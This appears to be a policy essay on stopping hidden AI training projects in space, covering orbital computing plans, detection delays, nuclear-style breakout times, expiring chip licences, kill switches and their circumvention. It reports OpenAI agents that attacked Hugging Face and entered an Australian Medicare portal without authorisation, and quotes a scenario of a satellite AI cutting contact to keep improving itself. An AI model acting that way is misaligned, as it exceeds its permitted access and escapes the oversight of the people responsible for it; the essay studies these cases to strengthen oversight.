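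Radiation does not always increase with distance from Earth. On the way to Mars, an instrument on NASA's Curiosity rover measured a dose equivalent to about 18 rad a year. This is much less than Google expects in low Earth orbit, where satellites pass through particles trapped by Earth's magnetic field. The advantage is smaller than the difference in dose, because a rad from cosmic rays damages chips more than a rad from protons, and solar storms add bursts of radiation. Radiation near Jupiter is far higher, and an unshielded chip on its moon Europa would receive about 500 rad a day. In four days it would reach the dose that disrupted Google's memory chips. Builders could cover the chips with several metres of rock or ice, but they would need to bring digging machinery.

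### Failures without spares

Large training runs break down often even on Earth. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. It traced more than half of them to the chips or their memory, or roughly ten faults a year for every 100 chips, though some of those chips may have worked again after a reset. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, assumes in its cost model that 9% of chips in orbit fail each year. Nobody has yet run enough AI chips in space to check that rate.

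If the 9% annual failure rate is right and nobody replaces the dead chips, the 100,000-chip project's 145-day run takes only about three days longer, while the 10,000-chip project's run takes five years instead of four. A site that never receives spares can do no more total work than it would in about 10.6 years at full strength. With 10,000 chips, that is 2.7 times the computing used to train Grok 4, so a model needing ten times as much as Grok 4 would be out of reach without better methods. To keep 10,000 chips working for ten years, the builders would have to bring about 9,000 spares.

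On Earth, technicians replace failed chips by hand. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the simplest alternative in space is to send extra chips, and Leicht, who calls maintenance there "near-impossible", reports that the industry plans to do this. Brandon Lucia, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks repair in orbit could cost ten or even a hundred times as much as on the ground, according to WBOI's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). Those estimates are for satellites a few hundred kilometres up. A site in the asteroid belt could not get a replacement part for months or years unless its builders had brought one.

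### Computing in space today

The amount of AI computing now in space is tiny. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud put a refrigerator-sized satellite with one Nvidia H100 into orbit (Urbain, 2025, *Eyes turn to space to feed power-hungry data centers*). Starcloud later ran one of Google's AI models on it. Google launched four of its TPUs on 1 October 2026 as a test for Project Suncatcher, its plan for AI data centres made of satellites flying in close formation. At the end of that month, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced the first AI response from one of these chips in orbit, a haiku. The satellite generates up to 1 kW, enough to run one chip at a time for around 20 minutes, according to ETV Bharat's *Google's Space Satellite Runs AI In Orbit For The First Time* (2026). ACS gives 15 minutes, after which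 the satellite has to pause and cool. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the laser links between them.

China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has more satellites but little more computing power. Its developers launched the first twelve in May 2025 and reported a combined speed of 5 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, about the same as two or three H100s. They plan 2,800 satellites with 200 times that speed, equal to only about 500 H100s. NSDPI considers the constellation part of China's military and intelligence strategy, and its satellites mainly process data in orbit. The Moon has even less computing power. The American company Lonestar sent a small data-storage unit there in early 2025, on a lander that fell on its side.

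The plans are thousands of times larger. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, a project called Starmind. SpaceX must begin by November 2033, have 100,000 in orbit by November 2035 and have half the total there by 2038, according to Mathur's *Data centres in space?*. Elon Musk has promised a first launch in late 2027, according to *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* in The Straits Times. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists applications by Starcloud to launch up to 88,000 satellites and by Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, to launch 51,600.

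| Design | Power per unit | Status | Units needed for 140 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's prototype | up to 1 kW | in orbit | 140,000 |
| SpaceX's Starmind satellite | 175 kW on average | approved, none launched | 800 |
| Starcloud's planned satellite | about 230 kW (20 gigawatts ÷ 88,000) | application filed | about 600 |
| Satellite with chips and radiators built into its solar panels | 16 MW | study | 9 |
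| Chain of computers and solar panels on a tether | 2 to 20 MW | study | 7 to 70 |

The tethered design comes from *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Both studies in the table are about running finished models. Training is harder for a satellite fleet because the chips must exchange data constantly. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want links of about 10 terabits a second between satellites, while the commercial links they surveyed reach at most 0.1. They would fly the satellites 100 to 200 metres apart to get that speed, and have reached 0.8 terabits a second in each direction in a laboratory. NSDPI nevertheless expects training to be among the first uses of orbital data centres because it doesn't require instant answers, while Leicht expects it to be "fringe but doable" in the 2030s. A hidden project on an asteroid could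 avoid the problem by connecting its chips with ordinary cables.

### Doubts about the plans

Most doubts about orbital data centres concern cost. NSDPI's model puts a one-gigawatt data centre in orbit at $135.6 billion over five years, against $16.6 billion on the ground, excluding chips in both cases. Google is more optimistic, estimating that if launch prices fell from about $3,600 a kilogram to $200, launching a satellite's power supply would cost about as much per year as a ground data centre pays for electricity. But that comparison leaves out the cost of the satellites. In NSDPI's model, the total is still $58.9 billion at a launch price of $1 a kilogram, so satellites would also have to become much cheaper for orbital data centres to match the cost of those on the ground.

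Google thinks the $200 price is possible by about 2035 if SpaceX's Starship rocket flies around 180 times a year. Starship has never flown more than five times in a year, according to Cybernews' *Google AI chips in space face a launch cost test*. Travis Beals, who leads Project Suncatcher, told NPR he does not expect computing in space to be cheaper within five years, and Bezos has guessed it could take up to two decades. Amazon's satellite business told the FCC that launching a million satellites could take centuries. It competes with SpaceX, so it has an interest in saying so, but SpaceX has only about 11,000 satellites in orbit now.

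A hidden project does not have to compete commercially with data centres on the ground. By NSDPI's model, 140 MW in Earth orbit would cost about $19 billion, plus $3 billion or $4 billion for 100,000 H100s. A government could pay that, as could a few companies, though a site in the belt would cost more. Doubts about whether orbital data centres can compete commercially matter more for when large numbers of rockets and chips will be in lawful use beyond Earth. If SpaceX met its 2035 deadline, its satellites would have 125 times the power of the 100,000-chip project, but they would be in low Earth orbit, where enforcers can reach them quickly. Nobody has published a comparable plan for the asteroid belt, so for now a project there would have to bring its own chips.

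## How much time passes before anyone acts: detection, doubt and decision

Builders may need years to ship chips to the asteroid belt, set them up and train a model, but enforcers can use only the time left after they notice the project. In the hypothetical case from the first section, enforcers need 34 months to decide, wait for a launch, travel and shut the site down.

### The nuclear precedent

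Governments have made similar calculations about nuclear weapons for decades. *Breakout time* is the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it broke its commitments. The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers limited Iran's enrichment machines and uranium stock largely to lengthen this time. American officials said the deal would extend it from two or three months to at least a year, giving other governments time to notice a violation and respond before Iran had enough uranium for a bomb.

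The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons, uses a related measure called *conversion time*. Its safeguards glossary defines this as the time a country would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency assumes that the country already has the factories, has tested the process, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts. Conversion time does not include the time needed to move the material or assemble the bomb.

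According to an IAEA rule quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should be able to detect a diversion within roughly the conversion time. They may take longer in a country where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. Like conversion time, a hidden AI project's development time depends on what the developers start with. The table lists both sets of times from shortest to longest. The AI times are for a model that takes as much computing as Grok 4.

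| Nuclear starting point | Time to bomb parts | AI starting point | Time to finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | A stolen finished model | hours to days |
| Pure compounds or mixtures of the same materials | 1 to 3 weeks | A known recipe and 1,000,000 H100e | about 2 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | A known recipe and 100,000 H100e | about 5 months |
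| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | A known recipe and 10,000 H100e | 2 to 4 years |

Two of the IAEA's practices would suit AI enforcers. One is to assume that the violator has made every preparation it could. The other is to study what a country could do without judging whether it intends to, which avoids a long argument about motives.

The detection rule would be much too lax for space. If inspectors take the full conversion time to detect a diversion, they find out at about the time the bomb parts are ready. Detection that late may still deter a government that fears exposure, and sanctions and aircraft can still reach its territory. But enforcers in the belt example must detect the project at least 34 months before it succeeds. If the chips were already in place, no detection system could do that for any starting point in the table except the last, and then only if the developers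 took nearly three years or longer.

Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage of knowing how much material matters. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as the amount from which someone might make a bomb. Nobody has a comparable figure for the computing that dangerous AI requires. Stolen uranium also leaves a gap in the accounts, while a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Chips are closer to uranium, since inspectors can count them. But a detection deadline for AI would have to get shorter as methods improve, while one for uranium can stay the same from year to year.

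### From a first sign to an order

The 100,000-chip project would give off about 140 MW of heat. An asteroid 1 km wide at the distance of Ceres absorbs roughly 130 MW of sunlight and gives it off again as heat, so the project would about double the asteroid's heat output. Astronomers estimate the sizes of many asteroids from their heat, and at first they might conclude that their catalogue listed the wrong size for this one. They could not check by looking for the building, because at 300 million km the James Webb Space Telescope cannot separate details less than about 100 km apart, and the whole asteroid would appear as a point of light.

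Enforcers would next ask whether anyone owns the site. A lawful operator could answer in a day and invite an inspection, while silence or a false answer would be grounds for suspicion. But asking would alert the builders that someone has noticed them, so enforcers may want better evidence first.

Astronomers could check the first sign by measuring the asteroid's heat at other wavelengths, because a radiator at 80 °C gives off most of its heat at shorter wavelengths than rock at around −100 °C. They might have to wait, since the asteroid is too close to the Sun in the sky to observe for weeks or months at a time. If telescopes cannot settle the matter, governments may want to send a probe before the main mission. In the invented example, a probe that waits 9 months for launch and travels for 18 would deliver its pictures 27 months after the first sign. If the main mission waited for those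 pictures and then another 9 months for launch, the whole response would take 55 months. Enforcers would then have to notice a 60-month project within its first five months.

Governments then have to agree on what the evidence means, and one of them may be the project's sponsor. Even honest governments may distrust data from a rival's telescope. Under the Iran nuclear agreement, if inspectors asked to visit an undeclared site and Iran objected, the dispute could last at most 24 days before Iran had to admit them or be in violation. An agreement on AI could set similar deadlines for sharing raw observations and answering questions about a site.

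The last step is permission to use force. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, enforcers start with diplomacy and sanctions and move to disruption if those fail. This order makes sense against a country on Earth, where each measure can follow the last within days. But if enforcers waited for sanctions to fail before launching toward a site in the asteroid belt, they would add the whole sanctions period to C. They would do better to launch while diplomacy continues, with a ship equipped for the most forceful measure they might eventually approve.

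### Can rivals see enough to act?

Most published argument about acting against AI projects concerns rival states on Earth. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers. They argue that intelligence agencies can learn about a rival's project fairly easily, and that states can then disrupt it by covert sabotage or cyberattacks, or ultimately by missile strikes. They also argue that burying a data centre would not protect it, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

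*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) accepts the aim of deterrence but doubts that either side could see the other's progress well enough. Chips, computing power and data centres may be poor guides to progress, since better methods matter too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to report, and developers may spread the work over many companies and sites. Spying could also worsen the race, because a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to catch up.

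The critic worries mainly about how governments would act on poor information. If China bought a large stock of chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. If American agencies missed a new kind of model, China might reach superintelligence first. Each side would know that the other was afraid, and so would have a reason to strike early.

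Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that governments do not have to rely on spying. They also want states to agree in advance on what would provoke each level of attack, and they suggest that AI systems could one day check a rival's code on site and report only whether it complies. The critic replies that such tools do not exist and might come too late. That seems a fair objection to AI inspectors but a weaker one to ordinary inspections.

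How much the dispute matters for a hidden project depends on what the agreement bans. Under MIRI's halt, an undeclared hall of 100,000 chips is a violation whatever the chips are computing, so enforcers would not need to measure the project's progress before deciding to act. They would still need a rough estimate of its progress to know how long they had, and the critic's doubts apply fully to that estimate. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a licensed slowdown, could allow data centres in space. A telescope could detect the heat from a lawful site but could not show whether its chips were serving customers or training a forbidden model, so enforcers would need inspectors or monitoring devices already there.

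The claim that sabotage is easy is also weaker for distant sites. Spies can read staff messages at a company or recruit an employee, but a site in the asteroid belt may have no staff and little contact with Earth. Anyone who wanted to sabotage it during construction would have to travel there first. Evidence would be easiest to find on Earth, among the people who bought the chips and arranged the launches. The paper also suggests threatening things the sponsor values other than its AI, and this can still work when the site is far away. If enforcers can show that a particular government is behind the site, they can put pressure on that government within days and may not need a spacecraft. The threat would not work against a group with nothing left on Earth.

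### Two delays in 2026

Nobody has measured how long enforcers take to act against a hidden AI project, but dated records from two incidents in 2026 show how long people took to notice unauthorised behaviour by AI systems, find out what had happened and respond. Both incidents involved agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was running internally.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, but still did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was affected. OpenAI found signs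 of trouble on its own systems on 19 July. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced that it was responsible the next day.

OpenAI then had to shut down a model on its own computers, which required no one else's permission. According to its own technical report, staff had reported all work with that family of models stopped by 23 July, the company ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had found still running. The clean-up lasted nine days after OpenAI identified its agents, and identifying them had also taken nine days. Enforcers who reach a distant site may likewise need time after the first shutdown to be sure that no copy is still running.

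The second incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, American time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages the Australian government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
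|---|---|---|
| From the entry until OpenAI had recorded it internally | 18 June to 12 August | up to 55 |
| Until OpenAI emailed the Australian agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the agency confirmed the weakness in its portal | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| Until OpenAI briefed officials on what the agent had done | 15 to 22 September | 7 |

OpenAI found the entry while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. It had the evidence from the first day, but nobody had read it. The week before appearing at an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October, the company said its AI models were helping to search about 50 petabytes of records, using some 7,000 chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The same problem could arise if telescopes recorded an asteroid's extra heat long before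 anyone examined the data. More analysts or more automated searching would then reduce D without new telescopes.

OpenAI waited another 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, its strategy chief Jason Kwon told the inquiry. Kwon said the company had learned to give warning even when its information was incomplete. By October, it had an alarm for unauthorised internet use during training and had reported another incident to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Some of the delay therefore came from habits that people can change quickly when they have a reason to.

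Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived, and a weekend passed before they began to verify it. The prime minister's office heard about it after nine days. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until a briefing on the twelfth day.

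These 12 days are the closest either case comes to the decision time C, but they are probably a low estimate for a hidden project, because the party responsible had confessed and was supplying the evidence, and no one was asking for permission to use force. But the data was not very sensitive, so officials had less reason to hurry than if they had suspected a secret attempt to build dangerous AI. Six months for C, as in the invented example, looks plausible for a dispute among governments that do not trust one another, but neither case confirms it.

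Detection could take much longer than in either incident. Kwon agreed that the Medicare entry might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants the investigation to establish why government systems missed it. The builders of a hidden project would not report it, so D would depend on how soon enforcers found it or someone inside revealed it.

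Signals cross the solar system quickly compared with these delays. Even a round trip to Neptune takes under nine hours. The Australian agency left its email unopened for about four times as long, and 96 days passed between the agent's entry and the briefing. Light lag is comparable to such delays only in the Oort cloud, where a signal could take weeks or, at the far edge, more than a year to arrive.

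### The cost of a false alarm

Enforcers could shorten C by acting on the first sign, but they would then send many missions to harmless rocks. Suppose a yearly heat survey covers a million asteroids and wrongly flags one in 100,000. That would produce ten false alarms a year, or a hundred in a decade. If one real project appears in that decade and the survey catches it, each alarm has about a 1% chance of being real.

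Suppose that astronomers check each alarm again with a different instrument, and that this check clears 99 of every 100 harmless asteroids and never clears a real project. After ten years, about one false alarm remains alongside the real one, so each remaining alarm has an even chance of being real. A third check of the same quality would raise that to 99%. These calculations assume that the errors are independent. If an unusual kind of rock looks like a project to every instrument, the extra checks help much less.

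In money alone, enforcers could afford to launch on weak evidence. A mission is worth sending if

q × s × L > F

where q is the chance that the alarm is real, s the chance that the mission would stop a real project in time, L the loss it would prevent and F its cost. With q at 1%, s at 50% and a $10 billion mission, L has to exceed $2 trillion, about a week of the world's economic output. Anyone who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone would put L far higher than that.

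The number of ships is a tighter limit. If a mission to the belt and back takes a ship four years, ten missions a year would keep 40 ships away at any time. If enforcers launched only after an alarm had passed the second look, they would have less than one ship away on average. A few months of checking could therefore keep dozens of ships off pointless trips and available if a real project turned up elsewhere.

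Damaging an innocent site would be worse than wasting a ship. If enforcers wrecked another state's mine, its government might treat this as an act of war, which is also the danger that the AI Frontiers critic sees in false alarms on Earth. But enforcers in space can send the ship while they are still unsure and decide during the journey whether it should act, an option the critic does not consider.

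Good launch dates for the middle of the belt come about every 15 months. In the invented example, the next one falls 15 months after first notice, with 6 months spent on the decision and 9 on waiting. Governments could debate for all 15 months without delaying the launch, as long as engineers prepared the ship in the meantime. If approval took 16 months, the ship would have to wait until about month 30. If governments launched on the earlier date before they had reached agreement, they would have another 18 months while the ship travelled to study the asteroid and question possible owners.

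As the ship approached, its cameras would give the governments their best view of the project, and an order to stop or proceed would reach the ship within the hour. But the builders might see the launch and hurry their work, and a government that opposed the mission might refuse to believe that the final decision was still open. The governments would also need to decide before the launch who could give the final order. If every coalition member had to agree, one that secretly sponsored the project could withhold its consent until the ship had arrived and the chips had finished their work.

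## What enforcers can do at the speed of light

An order to a ship in the asteroid belt takes about half an hour to arrive. Enforcers could signal the builders or their chips just as quickly, without waiting for a launch date. The table gives each region's *light lag*, the time a signal takes to get there.

| Region | Light lag, one way | Question and answer | Longest gap behind the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
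| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | none on the near side |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes | 14 days |
| Asteroid belt | 10 to 35 minutes | 20 to 70 minutes | 7 days |
| Jupiter | 35 to 52 minutes | 1.2 to 1.7 hours | 5 days |
| Saturn | 70 to 90 minutes | 2.3 to 3 hours | 5 days |
| Uranus | 2.4 to 2.9 hours | 5 to 6 hours | 4 days |
| Neptune | about 4 hours | about 8 hours | 4 days |
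| Kuiper belt | 4 to 7 hours | 8 to 14 hours | 4 days |
| Oort cloud | 12 days to 19 months | 24 days to 3 years | 4 days |

About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and the hot gas around the Sun garbles radio signals. NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft for about two weeks, while the planet is within roughly two degrees of the Sun in the sky. The last column applies the same two-degree rule to the other bodies. Mars has the longest gap because it moves across the sky almost as fast as the Sun does, while the Sun soon moves past slower, more distant bodies. A relay satellite well to one side of the Earth–Sun line could close the gap by sending signals around the Sun, adding a few minutes' delay.

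### Orders and threats

An order works on people whom the sender can punish or reward. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July, would require developers of the most expensive AI systems to keep the means to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a dangerous incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, or $2.9 billion over the 145 days of the 100,000-chip training run, which is roughly the price of the chips.

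The bill would apply only to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering such a system to others. A hidden project sells nothing, so it would be exempt. The bill might not even cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it, because the attack began during an internal test of an unreleased model and the bill excludes structured tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill was still in a House committee in late November.

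Enforcers could also send messages to the people at the site. A crew with families on Earth, or with plans to return there, has something to lose. Light lag would not prevent a negotiation, since the two sides could exchange about 20 questions and answers a day if the site were 35 light-minutes away. But the builders would also learn from the message that someone had found them. If they expected to finish before any ship could arrive, they would have more reason to hurry than to surrender.

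Cutting off supplies would be too slow. If 9% of the chips fail each year, a site that receives no more spares would still have about half its chips working after seven years. A site run entirely by machines may also have nobody to threaten. Leicht thinks that if an AI running on satellites stopped answering its owners, an unprepared government would have to choose between shooting down its own industry's satellites and hoping that the company still cared about court orders.

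### Licences that expire

The simplest way to stop a machine by signal is a remote shutdown, in which a receiver at the site cuts the power when it gets a valid command. The command arrives as soon as light can cover the distance, but it does nothing if the builders have switched off the antenna. An *expiring licence* avoids this problem because the chip stops when no renewal message arrives.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes how a regulator could license the use of ordinary AI chips. The regulator issues each chip a licence, a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number that prevents the owner from using the file twice, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before accepting the licence. As the chip runs, it subtracts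 cycles from the allowance, and at zero it halts until it gets a new licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which an H100 running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. The owner can bring the licence to the chip by any route, so the chip needs no network connection.

For a distant site, a licence that ends on a fixed date would be stricter. If each licence lasts L days from issue and the regulator stops renewing, the last licence runs out at most L days later, wherever the chip is. The chip already holds the expiry date, so the regulator doesn't have to send a signal to end the licence.

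Enforcers cannot make L as short as they like, because a lawful site has to receive each renewal before the old licence ends. If B is the longest gap in contact,

L > B + light lag

On Mars, the licence length L would have to be a little over 14 days, and in the asteroid belt about 7. With relay satellites, a day might be enough. A licence would take 19 months to reach the far edge of the Oort cloud, so to be valid on arrival it would have to last longer than most of the training runs in question.

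A 30-day licence would cover the gaps at every planet. If the regulator issues no new licence after the 100,000-chip run begins, the run could complete at most 30 of its 145 days, about a fifth. The 10,000-chip run could complete 2% of its four years. But a million chips could finish the same training in 14.5 days, well within one licence, and developers with a stolen finished model need only hours.

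Petrie's version counts cycles and ignores the date, which gives the builders somewhat longer. An owner who wants to avoid interruptions must hold a spare licence, so a chip could run for up to two licence periods after a refusal. Two 30-day periods would cover 41% of the 145-day run. Licences with fixed dates would need a clock inside the chip that the owner could not turn back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists real-time clocks and secure power sources among the components that chip-based controls might use.

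Licences could save enforcers a lot of time. For the belt project whose chips start up in month 24 and finish in month 29, enforcers who noticed the heat on the first day and sent a ship would shut the site down in month 58. If they immediately refused to renew a 30-day licence, the chips would stop by month 25. If they kept renewing it during six months of deliberation, the last licence would run out around month 31, two months after the project had succeeded.

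The regulator therefore has to refuse licence renewals by default and grant them only to owners who can show what their chips are doing. Enforcers would then not need to find the site, because a chip that nobody can locate would stop along with the rest when its licence expired. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* quotes Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, who objects that AI runs on so many devices that you would have to find all of it before you could switch it off. That is a good objection to a shutdown command, but a much weaker one to licences.

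Leicht makes the fullest case for building such controls into satellites. He argues that governments should not allow large amounts of AI computing into space without a remote oversight system and a kill switch that they control. He suggests that the most cautious version would be a dead man's switch, so that a group of satellites could not cut its communications and keep improving its own AI. Engineers would have to build in these controls before launch because nobody could add them afterwards. Without them, he expects governments either to underreact to a real danger or to blow up valuable equipment over a minor one. JURIST reaches a similar conclusion about privacy law, arguing that proof of compliance has to come from the hardware because a regulator cannot board an orbital server.

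### What exists today

No major AI chip on sale appears to need an expiring licence to run. In 2024, Petrie inferred from Nvidia's documents that the H100 already has the security features such licensing needs, including a check that stops the chip from starting if its firmware (built-in software) has been altered. He estimated that a firmware version of the licensing system could be ready within a year and a sturdier hardware version in two to four. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) mention a related commercial scheme, Intel On Demand, which lets buyers of some server processors switch on extra features later. They consider the firmware version easy to introduce but rate its resistance to tampering as low. They consider a sealed unit containing the AI chip and a small supervising processor much harder to tamper with, but it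 is still a concept that needs several years of research, so they recommend working on both at once.

American lawmakers are closer to requiring location checks. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have been diverted, for instance to China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows several methods, including periodic audits and a "ping", a signal that a chip exchanges with a trusted server. In early December 2026 the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

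In March 2026 the chipmakers' association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not answer questions about his account. It has since told foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can report where the chips are.

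Pinging chips would be an unusually good way to detect those that leave Earth, because no reply can travel faster than light. A chip that answers within a tenth of a second must be within 15,000 km of the server. A reply takes about 2.6 seconds from the Moon and about 20 minutes or more from the belt. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone answers in its place. A regulator could issue licences only to chips that reply quickly enough or whose owners have declared a site in space.

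The Chip Security Act may not apply to chips launched into space. The version that a House committee passed in March covers chips exported or transferred "to or within a foreign country" (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), so an American company that launched chips from Texas to an asteroid would seem to have no duty to track them. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the tracking requirement. Once it took effect, regulators would know where a chip was but would have no means of stopping it.

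### Where licences fail

Makers have produced some 20 million AI chips, and none of them appears to need a licence. Petrie suggests that a firmware update could add the mechanism to chips already sold, with access to future chips or the threat of losing a warranty as the incentive. Owners of smuggled chips have no reason to install it. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, several times the number the 100,000-chip project needs. Old chips wear out, so the number that work without a licence would fall over the years if every new chip needed one.

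Builders could also try to disable the mechanism. Petrie thinks physical attacks on his firmware version would take expensive equipment and might be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That gives some protection against a project that has to alter 100,000 chips, but very little against one that needs 38 to run a stolen model. O'Gara and colleagues want designs that could withstand even a government's engineers, and treat this as an open research problem. Distance makes tampering harder to detect, since inspectors can visit sites on Earth and check for signs of it, while builders in the asteroid belt could work on their chips undisturbed for years. An agreement could make them do this work before launch, when someone might notice, by sealing the chips and inspecting them at the launch site.

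A licence can also stop the wrong chips. If a Mars settlement's computers control its air supply, a broken relay or an office mistake on Earth could cause an emergency there. Gary Barlet, an executive at the security company Illumio, warns in ITPro that ordinary businesses could lose a model overnight through a hasty shutdown, though they have neighbours who can help. The Space Review expects embargoes beyond Earth to work through expired access keys, and raises the question of who can appeal when evidence about a distant site is late or corrupted. An appeal under the AI Kill Switch Act could take a week, which is too long for a settlement that has lost its air supply.

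Regulators could reduce this risk by exempting small numbers of chips. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would leave plenty of computing power for pumps and valves, and is less than half of what a 3-trillion-weight model needs. Regulators could also slow chips before stopping them, one of the milder steps that the AI Kill Switch Act asks officials to consider. Slowing the chips to a tenth of their speed would stretch a 145-day training run to four years and might leave a lawful operator enough computing power to keep essential equipment working.

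Someone has to hold the signing key. Anyone with a copy could license a hidden project, and whoever controls renewals could shut down a rival's industry. Petrie would keep licensing decisions away from chip manufacturers, which might worry about bad publicity if they refused a customer. Senator John Kennedy takes nearly the opposite view of shutdown switches for AI models. He wants the companies that own the models to control the switches, with no government involved, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Leicht favours government control but warns that such a system concentrates a lot of power, and he wants the rules settled before anyone needs them.

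As a partial remedy, Petrie proposes requiring several regulators to sign each licence. If the chip needs every signature, any one government can shut down everybody by refusing to sign. If it needs only one, a government can renew its own hidden project. With three governments and two required signatures, no government could do either alone, though two acting together could do both. For an agreement led by the United States and China, choosing a third key-holder might be as hard as negotiating any other part of the treaty.

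### Beams

A laser beam also travels at the speed of light and needs no cooperation from the chips. The trouble is that every beam spreads. Even with perfect optics, the spot it makes has a width of about

2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror diameter

A 1-gigawatt infrared laser with a wavelength of one millionth of a metre and a 10-metre mirror would produce a spot about 37 km across at 1 AU. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, while the strongest military lasers today produce hundreds of kilowatts. The mirror would be about as wide as those of the largest telescopes in use. At 1 AU, the beam would deliver about 1 watt per square metre, compared with 1,361 from sunlight at Earth. At the asteroid in the opening example, 300 million km away, the spot would be 73 km wide and the beam a quarter as intense.

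The beam's strength at the asteroid grows with the square of the mirror's width. For the beam to be as strong there as sunlight is near Earth, the same laser would need a mirror about 750 metres wide. Even that would do little damage, because satellites near Earth work in such light all the time. Aiming would be easier than delivering enough power, because an asteroid's orbit is predictable and a site on its surface can't move out of the way.

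At the Moon's distance, the same laser would make a spot only 94 metres across, with light more than 100 times stronger than sunlight. Enforcers could in principle burn a site on the near side of the Moon or in Earth orbit without sending anything there, although nobody has built a laser nearly as powerful. Farther away than the Moon, a beam from Earth is useful mainly for carrying messages. A strong radio transmitter could jam the link between a hidden project and its sponsor, but the project's chips would keep computing.

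### Landry's argument

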